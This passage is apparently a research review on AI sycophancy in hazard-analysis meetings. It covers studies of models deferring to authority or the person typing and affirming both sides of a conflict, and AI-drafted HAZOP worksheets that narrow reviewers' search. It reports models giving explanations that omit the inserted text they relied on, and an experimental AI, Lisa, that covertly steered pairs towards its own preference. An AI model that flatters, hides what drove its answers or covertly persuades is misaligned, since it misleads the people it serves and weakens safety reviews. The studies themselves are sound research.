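Rank within a profession can also affect whom a model agrees with. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) gave three small open models the same wrong answers to medical exam questions, attributed to people ranging from a first-year student to a board-certified physician. The answers misled all three models most when attributed to the physician. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) found that models generally yield more to users who claim expertise, though GPT-5.4 did so mainly as it became less certain.

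Two studies point the other way. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models agreed with wrong opinions regardless of the user's claimed expertise. In the experiment by Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, bad arguments, which included appeals to authority and popularity, worked no better as a group than plain repetition. The results may differ because saying that experts agree with you isn't the same as being introduced as an expert.

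A model that defers to expertise would not always side with the engineer. The operator knows more about deliveries, and a model might give their view more weight if the transcript described them as "operator with 15 years at the loading bay". If the transcript listed only the titles "process engineer" and "operator", the model might favour the engineer instead. Nobody appears to have tested models with the job titles of a hazard team.

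### The last speaker and the person typing

There is less evidence on whether models favour the last speaker. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) moved an authority's wrong claim from the beginning of a prompt to the end without changing the text. This made all five models more sycophantic, by up to 9.9 percentage points. The test used single prompts, so applying the result to people taking turns is an inference. If it does apply, an engineer who answers the operator's objection just before someone consults the model would have a small advantage.

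The evidence that models favour the person typing is indirect but fairly strong. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, models agreed significantly more with a wrong opinion when it began with "I believe" than when it began with "They believe". Models therefore seem to give more weight to the user's own view than to a view the user reports.

Models can even agree with both sides of an argument if each side prompts them separately. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes this as moral sycophancy, which means affirming the user's side of a moral conflict, whichever side that is. If judgements about safeguards work the same way, the engineer and the operator could each consult the model on their own laptops and each get its support.

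### When the worksheet already says "adequate"

Suppose the facilitator types, "We think the high-level alarm is an adequate safeguard. Do you agree?" The draft worksheet, also available to the model, says "alarm adequate". The facilitator's opinion is in the first person, is presented as the group's view and comes near the end of the prompt. If the operator has told the facilitator about the bypass, it may appear only as "operations raised a concern", which attributes the concern to someone else and omits the detail the model would need to assess it. If the operator has said nothing, the model's input contains only the view that the alarm is adequate.

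The worksheet entry alone could influence the model. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, asked six small open models a question, inserted six lines asserting the same wrong answer, and asked again. They varied who, if anyone, had supposedly given that answer:

| What the model saw before the second question | Correct answers it abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
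| The wrong answer from numbered people | 57.4% |
| The wrong answer with no source | 66.5% |
| The wrong answer from a panel of experts | 79.4% |
| The wrong answer in a retrieved reference | 80.4% |

So the models didn't need a speaker to defer to. In a separate test on two of them, one unattributed line influenced the answers more than one named speaker did. When the models explained their new answers, they usually gave reasons drawn from the question and did not mention the inserted text. If a hazard team asked why the alarm was adequate, the model might therefore give a sensible explanation about alarms without mentioning that it had relied on the worksheet.

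These models had at most nine billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, and current commercial models would probably show lower rates. Hu and Qu distinguish this effect from sycophancy towards a user, because the model may be treating the text as evidence. The result would be the same for the operator. Even a model with no sycophancy could reasonably endorse the alarm if everything it had read described the alarm as adequate and nothing mentioned the bypass.

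The effect also helps the operator if the right information gets into the text. When Hu and Qu inserted the correct answer with no source, the models corrected 63 per cent of their initial mistakes. An entry reading "operators often bypass this alarm during transfers" might therefore change the model's output more than a remark the facilitator paraphrases.

### Agreeing with every objection

If the operator types the prompt, a sycophantic model may support the operator just because they typed it, as it did with the engineer. That would help with the bypassed alarm, but the model would also support someone who typed an implausible concern, such as a meteorite hitting the tank.

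In a hypothetical study, people raise 50 objections, and ten of them point to real gaps in the worksheet. A model that endorses every objection adds 50 rows, 40 of them weak. At three and a half minutes per row, the average in the North Sea HAZOP that Turner timed, those rows would take nearly three hours. A more selective model might endorse nine of the valid objections and eight of the weak ones. Its 17 rows would take about an hour, and more than half would be worth having, but the team would miss one real hazard.

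A team with two hours to spare might prefer the first model, because a missed hazard can do far more harm than losing two hours. But if the time comes out of later nodes, the weak rows may displace hazards that nobody has raised yet. The model's support would also not help the team decide which of the 50 objections to take seriously.

Making a model more critical can also make it too dismissive. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 was less sycophantic but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A commentator that dismissed the operator's first tentative remark could silence them as easily as one that praised the engineer. A useful test would count both the real objections a model rejects and the weak ones it accepts.

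### What training and prompts can change

*FIGS* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which a small amount of extra training on synthetic examples reduced sycophancy. That work dealt with answers that change to match one user's stated view, a behavior researchers know how to score. There is no accepted test yet for siding with the wrong person in a meeting, so developers have no clear target for training.

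A team that uses a commercial model can't retrain it, but it can change its prompts. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues advise users to ask questions without suggesting an answer, to split hard problems into parts that are easy to check, and to ask for evidence instead of a verdict on open questions. For the tank, the facilitator could ask, "What would have to be true for this alarm to prevent an overflow, and which of those things do the documents confirm?" Without knowing about the bypass or taking anyone's side, a model could then point out that the documents don't show that the alarm stays in service during transfers.

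Changing "we think" to "the engineer thinks" might also make the model give less weight to the facilitator's opinion, but it would do the same to the operator's view if the facilitator reported that view in the third person. More reasoning helps mainly where an answer can be checked. At maximum reasoning, Sonnet 5 endorsed 25 per cent of personal choices instead of 44 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Luna still endorsed about 90 per cent.

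Instructing a model to treat everyone fairly may not be enough. Yang, Zhu and colleagues found that adding explicit policies for handling several users to the prompt had varied effects, and they caution against relying on such policies alone.

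## What agreeable AI does to people and groups

A model that sides with the engineer can do harm only if someone in the room listens to it. Researchers have begun to test whether people do. They have participants talk to more and less agreeable models, then record what the participants think and decide. Most of these experiments pair one person with one chatbot. A few put an AI into a group, but none of those groups was looking for hazards.

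### A supportive or contrarian teammate

Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, ran the experiment that comes closest to a hazard meeting. They recruited 905 people online and placed them in 572 three-member chat groups. Some groups were all human. The others included one or two AIs, but the researchers did not tell the human members this. Every member appeared in the chat under the name Kevin, Stuart or Bob.

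Each person did a task alone, discussed it with the group for ten minutes, then did it alone again. One task was to rank 12 items from a plane crash by how much they would help the survivors in deep winter. The researchers could check these rankings against an expert ranking. Another task was to decide whether a driverless car should sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians. The last was to invent a film plot.

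The researchers gave each AI one of two personas. The supportive persona praised ideas, asked what others thought and built consensus. The contrarian persona challenged or dismissed suggestions and interrupted any consensus. Each AI checked the chat about every 25 seconds and had a 50 per cent chance of posting each time, so it would have posted around 12 times in a discussion.

Three of the measures matter here. Psychological safety is members' shared belief that they can speak up without being punished or ridiculed. To measure it, people rated seven statements, such as whether team members could bring up problems and tough issues. For discussion quality, two raters who did not know which groups contained an AI scored the transcripts on how freely members shared ideas, how well they engaged with one another's ideas, and how far they got towards a conclusion. Individual gain was how much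 a person improved between their first and second attempts at the task. The researchers converted all three to standard deviations, so a difference of 0.5 is half the typical spread in scores.

The paper's main results compare all-human groups with groups of two people and one AI. A supportive AI raised discussion quality by 0.59 and did not significantly change psychological safety. A contrarian AI lowered quality by 0.86 and safety by 0.67. These figures come from the film-plot task alone, because the statistical model used that task as its reference point. The paper's average scores for each task give a fuller picture:

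| Difference from all-human groups | Film plot | Driverless car | Survival ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion quality, one supportive AI | +0.59 | +0.66 | +0.73 |
| Discussion quality, one contrarian AI | −0.86 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Psychological safety, one supportive AI | +0.15 | +0.35 | 0.00 |
| Psychological safety, one contrarian AI | −0.67 | −0.07 | −0.31 |
| Individual gain, one supportive AI | +0.34 | +0.13 | +0.39 |
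| Individual gain, one contrarian AI | −0.03 | −0.02 | +0.85 |

The paper also reports +0.88 for the contrarian AI's effect on individual gains in the survival task, which is how much more the contrarian AI helped with the ranking than with the film plot. The direct comparison with all-human groups is the 0.85 in the table.

These results don't fit the simple view that an agreeable AI suppresses disagreement and a contrarian one encourages it. Raters judged discussions to be better in groups with a supportive AI, and members of those groups felt no less safe. The contrarian AI made people feel less safe, at least when they were inventing a film, and an operator who feels unsafe may well keep quiet about a bypassed alarm. But the contrarian AI was also associated with the largest gains on the only task that had an expert answer to check against. A hazard study resembles both tasks, since the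 team has to imagine causes freely and then judge facts about the plant. The differences between tasks may be partly due to chance, because none of those for quality and safety remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

### What the scores leave out

The measure of discussion quality rewards agreement, because a group had to reach "a clear, well-reasoned consensus" to earn the top mark for progress. A hazard team could score full marks by sharing plenty of ideas about the solvent tank, building on them and agreeing that the alarm was adequate, even if it missed the bypass. If the operator had objected and the team had left the matter open, it might have scored lower for progress. The raters also read the whole chat, so a supportive AI's encouraging messages presumably raised the score directly.

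Disagreement may explain less of the gains on the survival task than it seems to. All five arrangements that included an AI beat the all-human groups on that task. One person with two supportive AIs gained 0.62 more than people in all-human groups, and this was the only difference besides the contrarian AI's that remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The gap between one contrarian AI and one supportive AI was 0.46, which could be due to chance after that correction. The exercise and its expert ranking date from the 1980s, so the AIs may have known good answers regardless of how agreeable they were.

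The contrarian persona also wasn't a fair example of useful dissent. Its instructions were to be "blunt, abrupt, mildly dismissive" and sometimes to sound annoyed or indifferent. Yan and colleagues found that a lack of positive emotional language in the AIs' wording accounted for part of the drop in discussion quality. A model that politely asks whether anyone ever bypasses the alarm would differ from this persona in both manner and substance, so the experiment can't show how such a question would affect the operator.

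The supportive persona was not really sycophantic either. It could disagree gently, and its instructions included inviting other people's input, which is the kind of chance to speak that the operator needs. The instructions did not include backing a particular person or endorsing a claim against the evidence. The comparison is therefore more between friendliness and rudeness than between sycophancy and independent judgement.

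One result suggests that a supportive member can offset a contrarian one. When one person discussed the film plot with two contrarian AIs, psychological safety was 0.88 lower than in all-human groups. With one contrarian and one supportive AI, it was 0.05 higher. This effect resembles the relief Asch's participants got from a single ally. It was weaker on the survival task, where safety was 0.60 lower with two contrarian AIs and 0.44 lower with one of each.

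The setting also differs from a hazard review at a plant. The participants were strangers of equal rank who typed for ten minutes and had no stake in a plant's safety. They recognised an AI teammate as an AI only 31 per cent of the time and mistook human teammates for AIs almost as often (28 per cent), whereas a hazard team would normally know which comments came from the model. Most importantly, everyone in a group had the same information, so nobody was in the operator's position of knowing something the others did not.

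### Agreeable advice and the decisions that follow

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* tested whether sycophantic advice pushes people further towards what they already favour. About 1,500 American adults each made ten decisions drawn from a set of 30, which included dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments, estimating a tax bill and updating a belief after new evidence. After reading about a decision, people indicated which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or first talked for a few minutes with a chatbot, which was an ordinary one or one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

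The ordinary chatbot was measurably sycophantic. Of the considerations it raised, 62 per cent favoured the user's initial leaning. Even so, it drew people with opposite leanings closer together. The researchers measured this by the gap between two averages, the final choices of people who had leaned towards a higher answer and those of people who had leaned towards a lower one. Among people who decided without a chatbot, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations. Talking to the ordinary chatbot moved the first group down by 0.11 and the second group up by 0.10, and the gap shrank by about a fifth:

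1.03 − 0.22 = 0.81

(The two shifts add up to 0.22 before rounding.) People's errors on tasks with a right answer also shrank by 0.12 standard deviations, and people became more confident in their decisions. Of the 249 researchers surveyed for the study, 82 per cent had wrongly predicted that the advice would push the two groups apart.

Sycophancy still removed nearly all the convergence that the ordinary chatbot had produced. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77 per cent of considerations favoured the user's leaning, and the gap shrank by only 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no change. People were no more divided than if they had never consulted an AI.

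The likely explanation is that the chatbots supplied information. More than a third of the ordinary chatbot's considerations went against the user, and people who expect flattery can discount the rest. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less, which fits this explanation. People also converged more when their conversations contained more objective facts, though that evidence is only correlational. The researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 models besides the two in the experiment, including some released in 2026. All 102 gave more supporting than opposing considerations, and about three-quarters were less slanted than the ordinary chatbot.

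An earlier study seems to show the opposite. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) examined personal conflicts, partly through posts on a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. When human readers had judged that the writer was in the wrong, AI models still affirmed the writer's actions 51 per cent of the time on average. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who received sycophantic responses were less willing to repair a conflict than those who received non-sycophantic ones. But the experiments compared sycophantic AI with non-sycophantic AI, so they don't show what people would have done without AI. The two studies are compatible if talking to an AI usually corrects people's views somewhat and sycophancy removes that correction.

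This may only partly reassure a hazard team. Suppose the engineer asks an ordinary chatbot about the high-level alarm before the meeting. The answer may favour the engineer's view and still include the point that somebody has to respond to the alarm, which could improve the row. But it can't include the bypass, because no document records it. In the 30 decisions, by contrast, the problem description and general knowledge were enough to produce plenty of relevant points. The engineer might therefore arrive with a better argument and more confidence, but still not know about the bypass.

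Unlike the operator, the participants also knew exactly what they had told the chatbot and could allow for its tendency to agree with them. If the model comments on the shared screen just after the engineer has spoken, the operator can make a similar allowance. But if "high-level alarm" has been in the worksheet for a week, the operator can't tell whether the model found support for it in the plant's documents or just repeated what the engineer had typed.

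### What users reward

Teams will use only models they can tolerate, so people's preferences affect which models end up in meetings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with four personas: its default behaviour, an "objective" persona that put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, and two sycophantic personas, one mild and one strong. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective persona finished with the right one 82 per cent of the time, the default 60 per cent and the strongly sycophantic persona 9 per cent.

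Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the personas. They liked the objective persona least. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, against 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. It was also rated lowest for respect. The sycophantic personas did no better than the default on any of these measures.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* similarly found no preference for extra flattery, with participants rating the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and slightly less enjoyable than the ordinary one. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 54.6 per cent of the 500 participants chose a sycophantic AI over a neutral and a challenging one, which seems to conflict with that finding. Those who chose it tended to say that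 it understood them best and was easy to talk to, rather than that its advice was more useful. But the neutral AI in this study was less agreeable than an ordinary chatbot, because the researchers used a second step to remove any validation from its replies. Taken together, the three studies suggest that people like roughly the amount of agreement that models already provide, so making a model less agreeable lowers its appeal and making it more agreeable doesn't raise it.

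A company that chose its HAZOP assistant based on a satisfaction survey might therefore reject the model most likely to stand by a correct objection. Disagreement itself may not have put people off, because Naveed and Fain did not vary tone and agreement separately. A warmer model that was just as independent might have scored well. They also measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so nobody in the study knowingly preferred a wrong answer.

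Participants lost confidence in their opinion in 14 per cent of discussions with the objective persona, compared with 4 per cent with the default, though the overall difference between personas fell just short of significance after correction. They changed their opinion at about the same rate with each persona. A drop in confidence would be welcome in an engineer who is wrong about an alarm, but not in an operator who is right about a bypass.

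In a separate test, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the personas. Those with the objective persona added about 15 words on average, compared with about nine for those with the default, but the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly. A critical model could likewise make a worksheet longer without making it better.

### Talking to colleagues afterwards

An agreeable chatbot might also affect a meeting it never joins. The operator could mention the bypass to a chatbot the evening before, get a sympathetic answer and feel less need to bring it up again. Ibrahim and colleagues tested something similar with 592 people, who described a personal problem and named someone they would normally discuss it with. They talked it over with a sycophantic or a neutral AI, then said how they expected a conversation with that person to go.

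People who had used the sycophantic AI were more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough, and they expected to need more effort to make the other person understand. Both effects were small, at 0.26 and 0.18 standard deviations respectively. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the sycophantic group would feel more strongly that they had talked enough than a random person from the neutral group about 57 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no effect.

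The researchers also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those in the AI groups had 12 conversations about personal matters. Users of the sycophantic AI reported being a little less satisfied with their social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they reported spending no less time with other people. This is some reason to doubt that operators would stop talking to colleagues.

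These studies concerned friends, partners and family, whom people go to for comfort as well as information. Reporting a hazard is part of an operator's job, and the hazard remains however sympathetic the chatbot is. The effect could even reverse, since rehearsing an objection might make it easier to state in front of the engineer. The study did not measure whether people went on to have the conversation they had described, so it is only weak evidence about speaking up at work.

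### Where the AI sits on the screen

A team can also make a model more or less prominent without changing the model itself. For *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a talking AI called Lisa that could join video calls, and tried it with 18 pairs of people who already knew each other. The pairs played consultants to a school and held discussions of 12 to 15 minutes on questions such as which rooms a school on Mars should have. Each person began with an assigned preference. Lisa had one too and, without the pairs knowing, subtly steered the discussion towards it.

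Every pair tried three arrangements. In the first, Lisa appeared at the virtual table as prominently as the people and could speak during a lull. In the second, Lisa appeared smaller, at the edge of the screen, and could raise a hand but spoke only when invited. In the third, Lisa was absent from the shared call, and each person could talk to Lisa in a private room, where Lisa had no access to the main discussion.

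When Lisa was in the shared space, the pairs cooperated more and examined her contributions more critically. They also felt socially obliged to respond to her, which gave her more chances to influence them. Deutsch and Gerard had expected a measuring instrument to exert almost no social pressure, but an AI with a name, a face and a voice may exert more.

In private, each person could decide which of Lisa's ideas to take back to the call. But people also used her to strengthen their own case, and her persuasion went unnoticed because it came across as validation. A hazard team could have the same problem if the engineer consults a model on a laptop and returns with "the AI agrees with me", because the operator can't see how the engineer worded the question or what the model left out. The operator can at least see a model's comment on the shared screen, and can challenge it unless the whole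 team already seems to accept it.

The compromise of having the model wait for an invitation gives power to whoever invites it. If the engineer or a hurried facilitator controls the button, they may call on the model when they expect support and leave it out when the operator raises a doubt. The study can't show which arrangement is safest, because it involved only 18 pairs, the discussions had no right answers, and each arrangement changed both Lisa's visibility and the users' control over her. Lisa also pursued an aim of her own, unlike a sycophantic model, which adopts its users' aims.

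### The links these experiments reach

The experiments bear very unevenly on the four links between the operator's knowledge and the final record:

| Link | Closest evidence | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Better accuracy after an ordinary chatbot's advice in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*; larger gains on the survival ranking in Yan and colleagues | Whether people recognise more or fewer hazards |
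| Voicing | Psychological safety in Yan and colleagues; the feeling of having talked enough in Ibrahim and colleagues | Whether anyone withholds something they know |
| Discussion | Discussion quality in Yan and colleagues; convergence in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*; loss of confidence in Naveed and Fain; scrutiny of the AI in Johnson and colleagues | Whether a team takes up a colleague's objection after an AI has endorsed the opposite view |
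| Record-keeping | None | Whether an objection stays in the worksheet |

The evidence on noticing is mildly encouraging, since even a slanted model can bring up things a person has overlooked. That helps least with a hazard that only one person has noticed and the model may have no way to find. In that case, it matters most whether the person speaks up, and the evidence on speaking up is the weakest. Psychological safety questionnaires measure how people feel about a team, but someone can feel safe and still say nothing because the matter seems settled.

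The experiments also don't test the three-sided situation in the tank example. In the one-to-one studies, the model agreed or disagreed with the person it was talking to. In the chat groups, it had a fixed manner towards everyone, and Lisa had a preference of her own. No one has yet given one group member a fact the others lacked, had an AI endorse a colleague's mistaken view, and recorded whether the member shared the fact.

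## How an AI-drafted hazard list narrows the team's search

A language model can discourage an objection without taking part in the meeting. Suppose that a week before the team reaches the solvent tank, a model fills in the row for "more level", with an overfilled tank as the cause and the high-level alarm as the safeguard. The engineer finds nothing wrong with the row, and the operator only has to say whether it is correct. If the cells had been empty, the operator might have described how deliveries really go. Because the listed entries are correct, nobody has a reason to ask what is missing.

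How much harm this does depends on how good the drafts are and what people do with them. Researchers have studied the drafts in some detail but have done very little work on how people use them.

### What AI-written analyses contain

The most direct test on HAZOP is *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* The researchers gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model the same piping diagram and prompt, then compared the results with a worksheet that experts had prepared. All four models scored above 86 per cent for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios were valid, so a draft can look much like an expert's work even when most of its scenarios are invalid.

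Gemini wrote the most scenarios, 34.3 per worksheet. At those rates of validity, about 7 to 13 of them would be sound, and a team would have to find and discard the rest. The models also relied heavily on procedural safeguards. For the solvent tank, one might be an instruction to watch the level gauge, which would depend on the same people who bypass the alarm.

The Llama model's drafts cost about one US cent per worksheet. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, report a system that writes about 200 rows in 20 minutes, and they expect engineers to shift their effort towards critical review. Reviewing those rows would take nearly 12 hours at three and a half minutes per row, the pace of the North Sea HAZOP that Turner timed. A company that bought the system to save time might not allow that long.

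Two papers for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium are more hopeful. Fulford and colleagues had experts on their water production system review the AI's HAZOP for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. Fulford's team sees a role for models in the early stages of finding hazards but advises caution elsewhere. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, Seldon (2025) compared AI-written safety documents with those of experienced engineers and concluded that models could help with documentation and traceability but not replace expertise. Both papers are case studies, so they can't establish how often a model would make mistakes at another plant.

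In *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026) report 70 to 90 per cent accuracy for FMEA, but found that poor diagrams made the output much worse. The models also could not reliably come up with new ways to detect a failure. That weakness would matter for the solvent tank, where the team needs a way to tell that the alarm is out of service.

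Models have had similar trouble with systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that looks for commands by people or software that would be unsafe in some circumstances. Siddique cites a study by Charalampidou and colleagues in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe commands that ChatGPT-4 listed. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out an STPA and a related analysis on their own. Neither model reasoned about the system as a whole or followed up on its own earlier output. The bypassed alarm is a problem of the whole system, because the hardware works but people at the loading bay habitually bypass it.

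### What newer models leave out

Most of these models are now old. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,000 car-industry hazard cases from a set of 3,000. All the cases involve the same fault, a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't, but the road, weather, speeds and surrounding traffic vary. The model must describe what could happen and who is at risk, then rate how often the situation arises, how severe the harm would be and how easily a driver could avoid it. A lookup table turns the three ratings into a safety level.

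The models usually identified the people at risk. But no model scored above 0.20 out of 1 for describing how the event would unfold in the given situation, which seems to conflict with the paper's statement that they generally do well at generating hazardous events. They also did poorly at assigning safety levels, with a best score of 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that weights rare and common levels equally. A crude program that applied fixed rules to a few facts about each case beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

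When the models were asked to write out their reasoning, the share of cases they put in the lowest category, which needs no special safety measures, rose from 14.9 to 41.0 per cent among cases that experts thought did need them. In a hazard meeting, a draft that underrated a case in this way would give the team a reason to move on.

The most common fault in the descriptions was missing context. In one case, the experts wrote that the car speeds up on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model wrote that the car rear-ends the vehicle ahead on a straight road, without mentioning the slope or the distance. The scenario printed in the paper gives the distance but not the slope. If the model received the same text, it lost credit partly for omitting a detail it had not been given, as it would with the bypass.

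In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) used still newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, in an STPA tool. For every command in a system, the tool creates a slot for each of four ways the command could be unsafe, and the model must fill the slot or explain why it doesn't apply. This produced between 45 and 183 unsafe commands per system. They measured whether the analyses covered a set of principles and whether different runs agreed, but did not check the hazards against an expert's list.

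No one appears to have published a HAZOP comparison using models as recent as these, or to have compared the leading models of late 2026 with expert hazard analysts. The late-2026 models reason far better than GPT-4o, so they would probably write more valid scenarios, but better reasoning would help less with local habits that no document records.

### When AI found what experts had missed

The best evidence that AI can widen a search comes from radiotherapy. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) studied software that plans patients' treatment. Earlier expert FMEAs of the software had found 68 failure modes for one type of treatment and 290 in a broader analysis. Each team member then asked a language model of their choice (ChatGPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or one of two smaller models) for more. The models proposed 190, of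 which the team removed 67 as duplicates and 44 as meaningless or irrelevant. The remaining 79 had not been identified in the earlier studies.

Three of the 79 exceeded the earlier studies' threshold for high risk, an RPN of 125. The highest-scoring was "QA step bypassed", in which staff skip a manual check because they assume the software has already done it. The experts gave it 8 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 9 for detection, for an RPN of 360.

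People skip checks and switch off alarms in many workplaces, so a model can suggest a bypass without information about any particular one. If the draft for the solvent tank listed "alarm bypassed during transfer" as a possible cause, the operator would only have to confirm it. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) makes the related argument that AI suggestions can get around an engineer's confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence of what one already believes.

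The radiotherapy result has limits, though, because no other human team searched for the same length of time. In the English antibiotics project, two FMEA teams shared only about a third of their failure modes, so a fresh human team might also have found dozens of new ones. Most of the 79 were also minor, with an average RPN of 36. The models had scored the same failures at 110 on average, mainly because they rated them as much more severe (7.3 against 4.1) and harder to detect. The experts did not look at those scores when setting their own. They also rejected the suggestion "hesitation to raise concerns or ask questions" as not meaningful.

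The experts had completed their own analyses years before any model contributed, so the AI could add to their list but could not have influenced what they put on it.

### The competence shadow

Many tools reverse that order. Fraunhofer IKS's *From "ChatGPT, list hazards" to Reliable Hazard Identification* describes a hazard assistant that generates candidate hazards after an engineer has checked a description of the system. The engineer then removes duplicates, flags irrelevant items and refines the list. Siddique calls having AI draft and people review the unexamined default in safety research, and has built a mathematical model of how it might go wrong.

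Siddique's "competence shadow" is the narrowing of people's own reasoning when they start from the output of an AI that is good at only part of the job. The paper proposes four mechanisms. The first is framing, in which the AI's draft sets what counts as a hazard. For an elder-care robot, an AI might list mechanical failures and collisions, and reviewers might then overlook how someone with dementia could react to the robot. The second is attention. Reviewers mostly check the list instead of searching for what it lacks, because only checking has a clear end and shows progress.

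The third mechanism is lost confidence. A hazard seems confirmed when the AI also found it, so a reviewer may doubt and drop one that the AI did not list. The fourth is time pressure, because managers cut the schedule when they see a draft appear in minutes. Of the four, lost confidence is closest to what might silence the operator.

Siddique gives each mechanism a factor between 0 and 1:

| Mechanism | Factor | Assumed value | Meaning |
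|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | α_frame | 0.8 | The reviewer can still think of 80% of the hazards |
| Attention | β | 0.3 | 30% of the effort goes into independent searching |
| Confidence | η_disagree | 0.7 | The reviewer keeps 70% of findings that the AI lacks |
| Time pressure | γ | 0.6 | The reviewer has 60% of the original time |

The first three multiply to give a combined factor:

α_eff = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168

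Let q_h be the share of all hazards that a person would find alone, and q_AI the share that the AI finds. When one person reviews the AI's draft, the expected share found is

Q = q_AI + (1 − q_AI) × α_eff × γ × q_h

Siddique assumes that the person would find 85 per cent alone and the AI 65 per cent:

Q = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.68

The reviewer with an AI draft therefore ends up with 68 per cent of the hazards, compared with 85 per cent for the same person working alone.

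Siddique assumed all of these numbers, choosing them to be plausible, and says that nobody has measured them in safety work. The paper presents its formulas as theorems, and they follow from its premises, but that doesn't show that engineers behave this way. The 65 per cent is the share of real hazards that the AI finds, whereas the 19 to 37 per cent in the HAZOP study is the share of the AI's scenarios that are valid.

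The average of 68 per cent understates the problem for hazards that only one person on the team knows about. The model assumes that reviewers keep every hazard in the draft, so the entire loss is among hazards the AI missed. The chance of finding one of those drops from 85 per cent to 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85, or about 9 per cent. The operator's knowledge of the bypass is subject to the same 9 per cent chance if the draft doesn't mention it.

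This estimate is probably too low. The attention and time factors are based on the assumption that someone with half the time finds half the hazards, but the operator already knows about the bypass and needs only a moment to connect it with the row. With the framing and confidence factors alone, the chance would be 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.85, or 48 per cent. On either calculation, the operator is much less likely to raise the bypass with a draft than without one.

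### Errors and sensitive assumptions

Siddique also works out how good the AI must be for a draft to do no harm:

q_AI ≥ q_h × (1 − α_eff × γ) / (1 − α_eff × γ × q_h)

The paper gives the threshold as 0.74, but the correct result from its own numbers is about 0.84 (0.85 × 0.899 / 0.914). An AI that found 74 per cent of the hazards would bring the total to only 76 per cent, nine points below what the person would find alone. The correction strengthens the paper's warning, because an AI would have to be nearly as good as the person it was helping to avoid lowering the total.

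The result also depends on how strong the four mechanisms are. With the same 85 and 65 per cent, the draft starts to help once the four factors multiply to more than about 0.67. A team that lost about 9 per cent to each mechanism, making each factor about 0.91, would do slightly better with the draft than without it. Siddique writes that the qualitative conclusions hold across a wide range of values, but the real product could well be above or below 0.67.

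In a second arrangement, k people and the AI analyse the system separately and then combine their lists. Siddique's formula for it is

Q = 1 − ρ × q_shared − (1 − ρ) × (1 − q_h)^k × (1 − q_AI)

Here ρ × q_shared is the share of hazards that nobody finds because everyone has the same blind spot. With ρ at 0.3 and q_shared at 0.4, this is 12 per cent. With three people, the formula gives 0.879, which Siddique presents as three points better than a person alone. But the result is still 0.878 if the AI finds nothing (q_AI = 0), so nearly all the gain comes from having three people.

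A fairer comparison uses the same number of people in each arrangement:

| Arrangement | One person | Three people |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts, people review | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| People and AI work separately | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| People work separately, no AI | 0.78 | 0.88 |

Working separately still does about 15 points better than reviewing a draft, so the paper's main recommendation holds. The 0.78 for one person working alone is also inconsistent with the 0.85 the paper gives elsewhere for the same case. The two figures differ because only the paper's second formula includes blind spots.

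The paper's figure of 0.80 for an AI confined to formatting and cross-references is also slightly wrong. If the separation between that work and the safety reasoning fails 15 per cent of the time and each failure affects half of the hazards, the result is 0.85 × (1 − 0.15 × 0.5), or 0.79.

### Letting people go first

Siddique's best result comes from having a person complete an analysis and only then asking the AI for gaps, which is roughly what happened in the radiotherapy study. The formula is

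Q = q_h + (1 − q_h) × η_accept × (1 − ρ_rev) × q_AI

The AI can now only add to the person's 85 per cent. Siddique sets η_accept, the share of the AI's valid suggestions that the person accepts, at 0.7. The remaining factor, ρ_rev, is the degree to which the AI follows the person's framing instead of exploring independently, which the paper calls reverse anchoring.

Reverse anchoring is a useful way to represent sycophancy here. A model that treats the team's worksheet as a view to affirm will suggest little that the team hasn't already written. The benefit shrinks accordingly:

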